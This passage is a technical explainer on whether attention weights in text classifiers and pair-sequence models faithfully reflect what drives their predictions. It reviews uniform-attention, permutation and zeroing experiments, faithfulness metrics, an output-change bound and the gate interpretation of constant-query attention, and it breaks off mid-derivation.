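# How task type and architecture change the faithfulness of attention weights

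## What attention weights are and how their faithfulness is tested

Attention is a component of neural networks that turns a sequence of vectors, usually one per word of a text, into a weighted average of those vectors. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the network computes new ones for each input. Because each word has its own weight, researchers often shade the heavily weighted words of a text darker and read this heatmap as a record of which words the model relied on. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), where they also inspected the weights in this way.

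Since 2019 researchers have disputed whether an attention heatmap shows which words drove a model's output, partly because people often confuse two questions. One is whether the model needs its attention weights or would do as well with an equal weight on every word. The other is whether the weights correctly rank the words by their influence on a particular output. Both answers vary with the task and the model's architecture.

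### From words to a prediction

Most of the early experiments used a small model that Jain and Wallace (2019) described in *Attention is not Explanation* and other groups later adopted. An embedding matrix gives each word a vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. An encoder then processes these vectors in order and produces a new vector, called a hidden state, for each position, giving $h_1, \dots, h_T$ for a text of $T$ words. The encoder was usually a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that passes through the text once from each end and keeps a running summary in each direction. Each hidden state joins the two summaries at its position.

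The vector $h_t$ mainly represents word $t$, but it can also contain information about every other word. This mixing is called contextualisation. In "not a good film", the vector at "good" may already encode the negation.

The attention layer now scores each hidden state against a query, a vector $q$ that stands for what the model is looking for. Two scoring formulas dominate. The additive one goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues:

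$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$ and $v$ are learned, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The scaled dot product is simpler:

$$e_t = \frac{h_t^\top q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

with $m$ the length of the vectors. It is large when $h_t$ and $q$ point the same way. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, used the dot product without the division, which arrived two years later with the transformer. Jain and Wallace tried both formulas and got broadly comparable results, so the choice between them matters less here than the choice of encoder or query.

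A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A word that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight, so heatmaps tend to show a few dark words on a pale background even when the scores differ modestly.

Last come the weighted average and the classifier:

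$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta^\top c)$$

where $\theta$ is learned and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Since $\theta^\top c = \sum_t \alpha_t (\theta^\top h_t)$, each position contributes its weight multiplied by $\theta^\top h_t$, the degree to which its vector favours the label. A heatmap displays only the first factor. A heavy weight on a vector with $\theta^\top h_t$ near zero moves nothing, and if every position has nearly the same $\theta^\top h_t$, any set of weights yields nearly the same prediction.

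### Where the query comes from

In a single-sequence task such as sentiment classification, there is nothing else to compare the text with, so the query $q$ is a learned constant. The term $W_2 q$ is then a constant vector $b$, and the additive score simplifies to $v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)$. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, treat the learned vector $v$ as the query and interpret it as the fixed question "what is the informative word". Their example is a restaurant review that calls the pork belly "delicious" and the scallops "a-m-a-z-i-n-g", the two words that most reveal the rating. They also point out that an all-zero $v$ makes every score equal and so gives uniform attention, with weight $1/T$ at each position. Training could therefore have produced a plain average.

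In pair-sequence tasks, the model also reads a second text, and the encoder's summary of that text is the query. In natural language inference, the model judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis provides the query, and the model scores the words of the premise against it. In question answering, the question provides the query. In one toy story from Jain and Wallace's experiments, John and Sandra each travel to the garden, and the question is "Where is Sandra?" If the question named John instead, the query would change, and possibly every weight with it, but the story's vectors would stay the same.

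In a generation task, the model outputs text. The query is the current state of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output word by word, and the model computes new weights for each word. Bahdanau and colleagues show their system translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". The weight jumps ahead to "Area" for "zone", then moves back to "Economic" for "économique" and to "European" for "européenne", so no single set of weights over the source could suit all three French words equally well.

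Self-attention, the mechanism inside transformers, computes a query from each position in the input text and scores it against the other positions. Even a model with only one input text therefore has many queries, which change with the input.

### Faithful, plausible, dispensable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. By this definition, attention weights are faithful to the degree that they reflect what determined the output. Plausibility is a separate property, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. To illustrate the difference, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would work better with this system because highlighted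 punctuation would warn them of an error, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights a sensible word such as "delicious" may look convincing, but it does not by itself show that the word determined the output.

Tests also differ in what they expect the weights to be faithful to. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) test whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states entering the attention layer, ignoring the encoder's earlier processing. They describe this as the lowest standard that attention might meet. Jain and Wallace apply a higher standard, which is whether the weights reflect the importance of the original words. A model can meet the lower standard but fail the higher one. For example, if the encoder has moved information about "not" into the vector at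 "good", a heavy weight there may correctly reflect that vector's importance but mislead readers about which word influenced the output.

Attention is dispensable when uniform or constant weights can replace the learned ones with little loss of performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". A dataset on which a plain average does equally well is a poor test of whether attention explains anything, but the weights learned on it could still be faithful. A model trained with learned attention may rely on three heavily weighted words, even if a second model, trained without learned weights, reaches the same accuracy using different evidence.

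Attention weights can also look steady and confident when the part of the model they belong to contributes nothing. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) reports such a case in detecting faked speech. One attention mechanism produced stable maps under two test conditions. In one condition, the weights correlated with the measured effect of interventions (0.62). In the other, they showed no reliable relation to that effect, and removing the attended branch lowered the error.

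Results like these fit Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, instead of asking whether it is faithful outright. They gave the hypothetical example of a method that is faithful on film reviews but not on question answering. Much of the later evidence on attention suggests the opposite pattern, with attention weights more faithful on question answering than on film reviews.

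### Changing the weights

Most tests alter the attention weights and record the effect on the output. The conclusions a result can support depend largely on whether the rest of the model could adapt to the altered weights.

If attention is uniform in both training and use, every position always has the weight $1/T$, and the encoder and classifier learn to work with a plain average. The difference in performance between this model and an ordinary one directly measures how dispensable learned attention is. It is weak evidence about the ordinary model's attention weights, because the uniform model's encoder is different and may have learned to store the evidence elsewhere.

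Applying uniform attention only at test time keeps the trained model but overwrites its attention weights. The result now concerns the model of interest, but a fall in performance could mean that the learned weights carried information or that the classifier received averages unlike any it met in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formalizes this concern as a condition called validity, under which an intervention counts only if training covered the altered states. Overwriting the weights of an ordinary trained model does not meet this condition. Little change in performance shows that the model did not depend on its exact weights, but a collapse may reflect either dependence on them or a reaction to unfamiliar input. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared models given uniform attention only at test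 time with models also trained with it. The gap between the two gives a rough idea of how much a model can recover by learning to work without the missing weights.

Random permutation shuffles the learned weights among the positions, keeping their values and the hidden states the same. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each input 100 times and took the median change in output. If that change is small, the position of the peak mattered little to the output and doesn't explain it. This could be because the text repeats its evidence or because the encoder spread one clue over many positions. A large change is again ambiguous, since the placement may have mattered or the output may have changed because the model was never trained on shuffled weights.

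Serrano and Smith use a narrower cut. They set the largest weight to zero and rescale the others,

$$\alpha'_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_{\max}}$$

so that they sum to 1 again. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards the zero vector in a way that training never produced. Then they do the same to a position picked at random and compare the two effects. In a broader version they remove positions from the top of the ranking downwards until the model's answer changes, and count how many removals that took. If a different ranking, for instance one based on gradients, changes the answer with fewer removals, the attention weights missed the positions that mattered most.

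Zeroing therefore helps test whether attention weights rank inputs by importance, which uniform attention hardly tests. However, it deletes a hidden state rather than a word, and the neighbouring hidden states may still contain what the word contributed. The method is still in use. In a version applied to *CVTA* (2026), a model for irregularly sampled time series, its developers masked either the three most attended variables or the three least attended. Only masking the most attended variables noticeably raised the error, and the developers took this as evidence that the weights are faithful.

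### Measuring the effect

Lost accuracy, or lost BLEU in translation (BLEU scores the overlap between a system's output and reference translations), is a natural measure of how dispensable attention weights are but a poor measure of their faithfulness. Accuracy depends on correct answers, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers to evaluate faithfulness because a good explanation should also cover a model's mistakes. Accuracy is also an average over a test set, so if altering the weights makes fifty right answers wrong and fifty wrong answers right, it stays the same even though a hundred outputs changed.

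Total variation distance avoids both problems by comparing the model's output probabilities on one input before and after the change:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}, \hat{y}') = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}'_i|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap. A shift from 90/10 to 60/40 between two labels gives 0.3. The measure can miss changes in a very confident classifier, because the classifier's internal score can change a lot while a probability close to 1 barely changes. Serrano and Smith compare outputs with a related quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jain and Wallace use that divergence to measure how far apart two sets of attention weights are, with a maximum of about 0.69.

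A decision flip records only whether the model's top answer changed, which makes it easy to interpret but fairly crude. If any one of three sentences is enough to mark a post as being about sport, removing one of them won't flip the decision, even if the model relied on it heavily. Translation has so many possible outputs that almost any disturbance might cause a flip, and Serrano and Smith consider the measure too coarse for such tasks.

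Kendall's rank correlation (τ) compares the attention weights' ranking of the words with an independent ranking, without changing the weights. It is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Jain and Wallace built the independent ranking in two ways. The gradient version ranks words by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out version deletes each word in turn, runs the model again, and ranks the word by the total variation distance between the original and new outputs.

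They do not present either ranking as ground truth, and they concede that the many irrelevant words in a long text add noise, which could make τ low even when the rankings agree on the few top words. They argue against this explanation by noting that gradients and leave-one-out generally agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention over a recurrent encoder. A harder objection to dismiss is that both reference rankings concern input words, while the weights concern hidden states. A low τ may therefore reflect how the encoder mixes information from different words, which leaves open whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly.

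Choosing among measures is not a neutral step. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures they compare apply to a set $R$ of highlighted words, with $s$ the probability of the predicted label:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

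Sufficiency measures how much the probability of the predicted label drops when the model sees only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when those words are deleted. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. The two scores can disagree while both being correct, as when a review contains "superb" and "wonderful" and either word would settle the label. Highlighting only "superb" does well on sufficiency because that word is enough, but badly on comprehensiveness because "wonderful" remains after "superb" is deleted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary by task and model.

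### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They found neither consistently in models with recurrent encoders. For many inputs, they could construct "adversarial" weights that were as far as possible from the learned ones but left the output almost unchanged. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, though they granted that the weights did better with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones. They objected that attention weights are computed by a trained component, which Jain and Wallace had bypassed by choosing new weights separately for each input, without showing that any trained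 model would produce them. The search was also almost certain to succeed, they argued, because it had to preserve only one output number and could often adjust more than a hundred weights. They added that finding a second explanation does not refute the first, since attention may provide one of several valid explanations. When they trained whole models to produce different weights, they did find some, though less extreme ones, so their reply narrows Jain and Wallace's claim more than it refutes it.

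Vashishth and colleagues proposed that whether attention weights explain a model's predictions depends on the task. They argued that in single-sequence tasks, attention with a constant query is only a gate that scales each position up or down, so its weights do not show the reasoning behind a prediction. Where the score also depends on a second text or on the decoder's state, altering the weights seriously damages performance, and they argued that the weights do reflect the model's reasoning in these cases. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, gives task dependence its own section, while *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. The proposal explains well why the early results seemed to conflict. But much of its evidence concerns whether a model can do without its attention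 weights, and a model can need them even if they don't rank the words correctly by importance.

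## Why text classifiers can often do without learned attention

Most early tests of whether models need attention used single-sequence tasks. On most of these datasets, a model that weights every word equally does almost as well as one that learns its weights. The arithmetic of the weighted average explains much of this result, and it also implies that equal weights should fail on long texts whose label depends on a few words.

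### Training with equal weights

In 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the bidirectional LSTM classifier from Jain and Wallace's experiments, fixed every attention weight at $1/T$ and trained the rest of the model as usual. Their six datasets all have two labels. SST (single sentences) and IMDb (whole film reviews) are sentiment tasks. AG News separates world news from business news, and 20 Newsgroups separates posts about hockey from posts about baseball. The other two consist of discharge summaries from intensive care. In Diabetes, the model decides whether the patient has a diabetes diagnosis, and in Anemia, whether the patient's anaemia is chronic or acute.

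The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds).

| Dataset | Average length (words) | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights | Difference | Extra errors per 100 texts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.9 |
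| SST | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 2.3 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | 2.7 |

The last column roughly converts each difference into additional wrong labels, using the class sizes and assuming that precision equals recall. On 20 Newsgroups, which has 334 test posts, the difference is about three posts. Anemia overtakes Diabetes in this column because only one in five Diabetes summaries is positive. F1 ignores correctly labelled negatives, so a few extra errors lower it a lot when few examples are positive.

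Training the same model twice can change its score as much as replacing learned attention with uniform attention does on some datasets. With learned attention, Jain and Wallace reported 0.88 on IMDb and 0.81 on SST, while Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained 0.902 and 0.831. Those gaps of about 0.02 are as large as the drop in score caused by uniform attention on IMDb and larger than the drop on SST. The Diabetes result is harder to attribute to chance, since both runs with learned attention (0.79 and 0.775) scored well above the 0.706 obtained with uniform attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the two news datasets from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case.

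### Equal weights imposed after training

Vashishth and colleagues compared the two kinds of uniform attention on a model with a single attention layer and on the hierarchical model of Yang and colleagues, which weights the words within each sentence and then the sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | Learned weights | Uniform in training and use | Uniform in use only |
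|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | single layer | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| SST | hierarchical | 83.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| AG News | single layer | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| AG News | hierarchical | 96.1 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| IMDb | single layer | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| IMDb | hierarchical | 89.7 | +0.2 | −6.5 |
| Yelp | single layer | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Yelp | hierarchical | 65.8 | −0.7 | −8.0 |

Averaged over the table's eight rows, accuracy falls by about 0.5 points when the model uses uniform attention in both training and inference, and by about 3.9 points when it uses uniform attention only at inference. The smaller loss is 0.6% of the original accuracy. The paper's text gives 0.1%, which does not match its own table, although either figure is small.

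Vashishth and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a model exposed to altered weights during training becomes more robust to them. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) derive the training updates for a classifier without an encoder, and find that each occurrence of a word affects the update of its vector in proportion to its attention weight. In a model with an encoder, the same factor multiplies the correction that each hidden state receives directly from the attention layer. Ordinary training therefore does little to correct the vectors at lightly weighted positions, because they barely affect the output. If ten words hold nearly all the weight in a 179-word review, switching to uniform attention after training gives 94% of the weight to the other 169 words, whose vectors have had little correction. Training with uniform attention from the start corrects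 every position equally.

This explanation fits the differences between datasets. On SST and AG News, where texts average 19 and 36 words, using uniform attention only at inference lowers performance by about 1 point. On IMDb and Yelp, which have much longer texts, it lowers performance by about 6.8 points. Length may not be the only reason, since Yelp's accuracy of about 66% suggests that it is also a harder task. Shuffling the learned weights at inference also lowers performance, by 4.2 points on average, and replacing them with random ones lowers it by 4.5.

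### How far a change of weights can move the output

The last step of the model puts a limit on what any change of weights can do. Write $s_t$ for $\theta^\top h_t$, which Sun and Lu call the polarity score of a position. Leaving aside a constant term, the output score before conversion into a probability is $S(\alpha) = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. Now keep the hidden states and swap one set of weights $a$ for another set $b$. The change is

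$$S(a) - S(b) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - b_t)\, s_t$$

Both sets sum to 1, so any weight that $b$ lacks at some positions must turn up at others. The amount that moves is the total variation distance, here applied to weights instead of outputs and written $\mathrm{TV}(a,b)$. When a small amount of weight moves from one position to another, the output changes by that amount times the difference between their polarity scores, and no difference can exceed the gap between the highest and the lowest score. Hence

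$$|S(a) - S(b)| \le \mathrm{TV}(a,b)\,\bigl(\max_t s_t - \min_t s_t\bigr)$$

With more than two labels, the same limit applies to the difference between the scores of any two of them.

Two five-word texts with invented numbers show the extremes. The first is from a film review, and the second is from a medical record that the model must check for diabetes.

| Review | Polarity score | Learned weight | Record | Polarity score | Learned weight |
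|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.8 | 0.05 | discharged | −1 | 0.05 |
| warm | 2.1 | 0.35 | home | −1 | 0.05 |
| and | 1.9 | 0.05 | on | −1 | 0.05 |
| funny | 2.2 | 0.45 | insulin | 5 | 0.80 |
| film | 2.0 | 0.10 | today | −1 | 0.05 |

In the review, the learned weights give an output score of 2.11, or a probability of 0.89 for the positive label, and uniform attention gives 2.00, or 0.88. Replacing the learned weights with uniform ones moves 0.40 of the weight, and the polarity scores span 0.4, so the output score could not have changed by more than 0.16. No set of weights could take the probability below 0.86 or above 0.90. Even moving all the weight to "a" would give almost the same answer, although a heatmap of the learned weights would darken "warm" and "funny", which a reader would find sensible.

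In the medical record, the learned weights give a score of 3.8 and a probability of 0.98. Uniform attention moves 0.60 of the weight across a score span of 6. This lowers the score by 3.6, the most the bound allows, to 0.2, and the probability to 0.55. If "insulin" and "home" swap weights, the score drops to −0.7 and the label flips.

Uniform attention does worse as the record gets longer. If the record had $T$ words, all scoring −1 except "insulin", uniform attention would give $(6-T)/T$, which is negative when there are seven or more words. At 1,858 words, the average length in Diabetes, the result is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 for a record that never mentions insulin.

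The bound treats the hidden states as fixed, so it applies only when a trained model's attention weights are shuffled, zeroed or made uniform. It does not directly cover a model trained with uniform attention, which learns different polarity scores. By the same arithmetic, though, one decisive word shifts that model's plain average by only $1/T$ of the gap between its score and the other words' scores. Training must therefore either give that word a much more extreme score or make the encoder copy the clue into many positions.

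### Repeated evidence and few labels

In real classifiers, the polarity scores can be close together because the text expresses the same opinion repeatedly or because the encoder makes the scores similar. The encoder seems to have done this for a negative film review from Jain and Wallace. The learned weights emphasise "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace then found weights that emphasise "was" and produce the same output. That output corresponds to a score of about −4.6, so if nearly all the new weight is on "was", the vector there must also score close to −4.6, although the word is neutral. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

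Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them, and it equals 1 when all the vectors point the same way. On eight single-sequence datasets, LSTM encoders produced values from 0.46 to 0.77, while vectors in random directions would give 0.02 to 0.25. If the vectors are nearly identical, every weighted average of them is nearly the same too. But conicity is only a rough guide to whether learned attention is needed. It is higher on Diabetes (0.61) than on Yelp (0.53), even though Diabetes is one of the datasets where uniform attention does worst. Vectors can be similar overall and still differ along $\theta$, the direction that determines the polarity scores.

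Repeated evidence has a similar effect on the bound. Suppose that one sentence has the largest weight $\alpha_{\max}$ and a polarity score of $s_{\text{top}}$, and that the rest of the text, with its weights rescaled to sum to 1, gives a score of $S'$. Removing the sentence then changes the output score by

$$S - S' = \alpha_{\max}\,(s_{\text{top}} - S')$$

Removing even a sentence with a weight of 0.9 makes no difference if the rest of the text favours the label equally strongly. Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern in hierarchical models on four datasets. In 84 to 90% of test texts, neither removing the most heavily weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision. When the top sentence had 0.4 more weight than the random one, removing it often had hardly any more effect on the output. The researchers attributed this partly to evidence being spread across the document,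 but still found it surprising because these models typically weight ten or fewer sentences.

Vashishth and colleagues tested whether a model still classifies IMDb reviews correctly when its attention weights are shuffled. Annotators looked at 100 reviews with learned weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and judged whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant. They judged the words relevant in 84% of reviews with learned weights and 12% with shuffled weights, but the share of reviews the model labelled correctly fell only from 91% to 84%. One of the shuffled reviews calls the film terrible, the acting lame and the writing bad, so the weighted average stays negative almost regardless of which words get the most weight.

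The small number of labels also makes the weights easier to replace, though perhaps only slightly. With two labels, the output depends on a single number. The weights of a 179-word review can vary in 178 independent directions, and holding that number fixed removes only one. With $K$ labels and $T$ words, $K-1$ differences between scores must stay the same, which leaves $T-K$ free directions, or 169 for this review with ten labels. Serrano and Smith's results come from datasets with five and ten labels, and most decisions stayed the same there too. Having few labels matters more for accuracy, because with only two, the score can change a lot without crossing the threshold between them.

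### Long records with a few decisive words

Jain and Wallace found one clear exception in their experiments. When their model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal, and their search for very different weights that gave the same output mostly failed. When it predicted no diabetes, such weights were easy to find. They conjecture that a few words are highly reliable signs of the diagnosis, and that the prediction drops if those words get too little weight.

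The bound predicts this asymmetry. A positive record has a few high polarity scores among many low ones, so their span is wide. A negative record has only low scores, so every set of weights leads to the same answer and training does little to favor one set over another. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model eight times from different random starting points and found that the weights on negative Diabetes records varied almost arbitrarily between runs. They also trained models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. When the weights were about as different as they could be, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.643 on Diabetes but only from 0.902 to 0.885 on IMDb. The predictions were hardest to imitate on positive Diabetes records.

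In another experiment, they processed each word separately, so the encoder could not move information between words, and they supplied the attention weights from outside the model. On Diabetes, this word-level model reached an F1 of 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.753 with weights copied from the trained LSTM. (Answering "yes" to every record would score 0.33.) On SST, the two figures were 0.812 and 0.824. The LSTM with uniform attention scored 0.706 on Diabetes, probably because it could spread information about a word to neighbouring positions before the averaging. So even on this dataset, contextualisation seems to hide part of the need for attention.

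Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to select as few words as possible while keeping the classifier's predictions accurate. On Diabetes it kept 46% of the text on average, the largest share among their eight datasets, compared with 19% on Anemia. A few decisive words may still be enough to identify a positive Diabetes record. The average does not show how many words a positive record needs, because it also includes negative records. Most Diabetes records are negative, and no short passage can establish that a patient does not have diabetes.

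Even when a classifier depends strongly on its attention weights, they may not rank all the words well. In Jain and Wallace's results, Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradients averages 0.38 for positive Diabetes cases and 0.47 for negative ones, the reverse of what the shuffling test might suggest. This is weak evidence against the weights, because irrelevant words strongly affect τ in a long text. In a record of 1,858 words, five decisive words appear in only about 0.5% of the word pairs that τ compares.

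More recent theory gives an idea of how the advantage of learned attention grows with length. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, model a text as $L$ vectors of random noise. In positive texts, $R$ of these vectors, at positions that vary from text to text, also contain a fixed signal of strength $\mu$. Averaging shrinks the signal to $\mu R/L$ but the noise only to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so what counts is the ratio

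$$\frac{\mu R}{\sqrt{L}}$$

If this ratio goes to zero as texts get longer, even the best classifier built on a plain average does no better than always choosing the more common label. For a fixed $R$, attention can separate the classes perfectly in the limit if $\mu$ stays above $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ by some constant factor. The largest noise value among $L$ positions is about $\sqrt{2 \log L}$, so a suitable query can pick out the signal. For a text of 19 words, $\sqrt{L}$ is 4.4 and $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ is 2.4, while for 1,858 words they are 43 and 3.9. These numbers only illustrate the trend, because the theorems concern very long texts and the best possible parameters.

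The same paper shows that two training steps are enough for the query to start aligning with the signal, although badly chosen settings can make it align in the opposite direction. The model has no encoder that could spread the signal, so its closest counterpart in the 2019 experiments is the word-level model, where uniform attention did badly on Diabetes. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a simplified attention layer can learn a task in which one word at a varying position determines the output.

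These theorems concern how well a model can perform. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, come closer to the question of faithfulness. They analyse a one-layer classifier on texts that each contain exactly one decisive word, with all other words equally common under both labels. If the query's direction converges during training, attention gives the decisive words the largest weights, but it excludes irrelevant words only under further conditions. Training also gives the decisive words larger polarity scores, so in this setting a word with a large attention weight also has a strong effect on the output.

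In experiments on IMDb and Yelp reviews, Wu and colleagues also found higher attention scores for words more closely tied to one label. Uniform attention performs almost as well as learned attention on IMDb, so learned weights can pick out informative words even where a plain average would do. However, according to Sun and Lu's analysis, positive and negative words can end up with attention scores of opposite sign if the constant that divides the scores is too large. A heatmap might then highlight the evidence for one label and leave out the evidence for the other.

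Clinical coding is still a natural place to look for faithful attention, and researchers now have better data for it. *MDACE* (2023) introduced clinical records with highlighted passages that justify each diagnosis code. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) compared current explainable coding systems with these passages and found a high overlap. The overlap is evidence of plausibility, but deleting the passages and checking whether the predicted codes change would test faithfulness more directly.

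## Is attention over a single text only a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues argue that because the attention layer in a text classifier reduces to a gate, its weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. The algebra holds up well, but the conclusion about reasoning does not follow from it.

### Turning attention into a gate

The gate comes from Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, who built a language model without recurrence. Each layer transforms its input $X$ in two ways. One transformation, $f(X)$, is the content. The other, $g(X)$, passes through a sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The layer then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

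$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

Content passes through where the gate is near 1 and disappears where it is near 0.

To obtain attention, let $X$ be the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ and let $f$ leave them unchanged. The attention score takes the place of $g$:

$$g(h_t) = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)$$

Since $v$ is a learned constant, this formula takes no input from outside the text. Replacing the sigmoid with softmax then gives $\alpha_t h_t$ at position $t$, which is the term the attention layer sums to form its weighted average. The match is slightly loose because Dauphin and colleagues' gate has a separate value for every coordinate of every vector, and their layer does not sum over positions.

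Replacing the sigmoid matters more. A sigmoid gate depends on one score, whereas softmax uses all of them. The two are still closely related, since a little rearranging gives

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\Bigl(e_t - \log \sum_{k \ne t} \exp(e_k)\Bigr)$$

An attention weight is therefore a sigmoid gate whose threshold depends on the scores of the other words. Softmax turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while plain sigmoid gates would turn them into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Adding a fourth word with a score of 2 lowers the first word's attention weight to 0.40 but leaves its sigmoid gate at 0.88.

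Softmax gates also cannot all close, because the weights must sum to 1 even in a text without useful evidence. The darkest word in a heatmap may therefore be only the least irrelevant one. Sun and Lu found an example in the text "is this progress", where all three words had negative attention scores and "progress" received the largest weight because its score was the least negative.

The reduction fails when the score also contains a second text $Y$ or a decoder state. The gate's input is then $g(X, Y)$, and the formula of Dauphin and colleagues allows only $g(X)$. One could still call this a gate in a looser sense, since LSTM gates also combine the current word with a running state. The practical difference is that, with a constant query, an encoder that reads the whole text could in principle output vectors already multiplied by $T\alpha_t$, whose plain average would equal the attention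 layer's output. An encoder that reads a story without seeing the question cannot scale the story's vectors to suit the question. This difference may be the most useful thing about the proposition, because it helps explain why text classifiers lose so little accuracy under uniform weights.

Vashishth and colleagues also exempt self-attention from the proposition. However, the one-layer classifier in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* uses only the query of a marker token added to every text. That query is the same for every input, so the proposition applies to this classifier.

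### Can a gate reflect the model's reasoning?

Vashishth and colleagues conclude from the reduction that weights in single-sequence tasks "cannot be interpreted as attention" and so do not reflect the model's reasoning. This conclusion also assumes that gates play no part in reasoning, and they give no argument for that. Dauphin and colleagues wrote that their gates let the model "select which words or features are relevant for predicting the next word", which is close to what people hope an attention heatmap shows.

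The proposition also applies to every other classifier with a constant query, including the diabetes classifier, where changing the weights does considerable damage. Being a gate therefore does not make the weights unimportant. The spread of the polarity scores can explain why the diabetes and film-review classifiers differ, but the layer's form cannot, because it is the same in both.

Competition between words is not essential to attention either. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) replaced softmax with a sigmoid in transformers for images, speech and language, and matched the originals' performance. They recommend subtracting $\log n$ from each score in a text of $n$ positions. This fixed threshold is nearly the one softmax would set if all scores were near zero. *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention*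 (2025) shows theoretically that the sigmoid version needs less data to reach the same approximation error. The queries in these models vary with the input, so the results do not apply directly to constant queries, but they make it hard to treat "gate" and "attention" as opposites.

There is also direct evidence that constant-query weights contain information about the words. On IMDb, Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-level model reached an F1 of 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.905 with weights copied from the trained LSTM. It reached only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to imitate the LSTM's predictions while using different attention. The LSTM's weights were useful to another model even on a dataset where the LSTM hardly needed them. This suggests that the weights are not arbitrary, though it does not prove that they rank the words correctly for the LSTM.

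A weaker claim survives, which is that a gate is only one factor in a word's contribution. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives this for LIME, a method that replaces random words of a text with a placeholder, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. For a long text of distinct words and a model with one set of attention weights, the coefficient of the word at position $t$ is approximately

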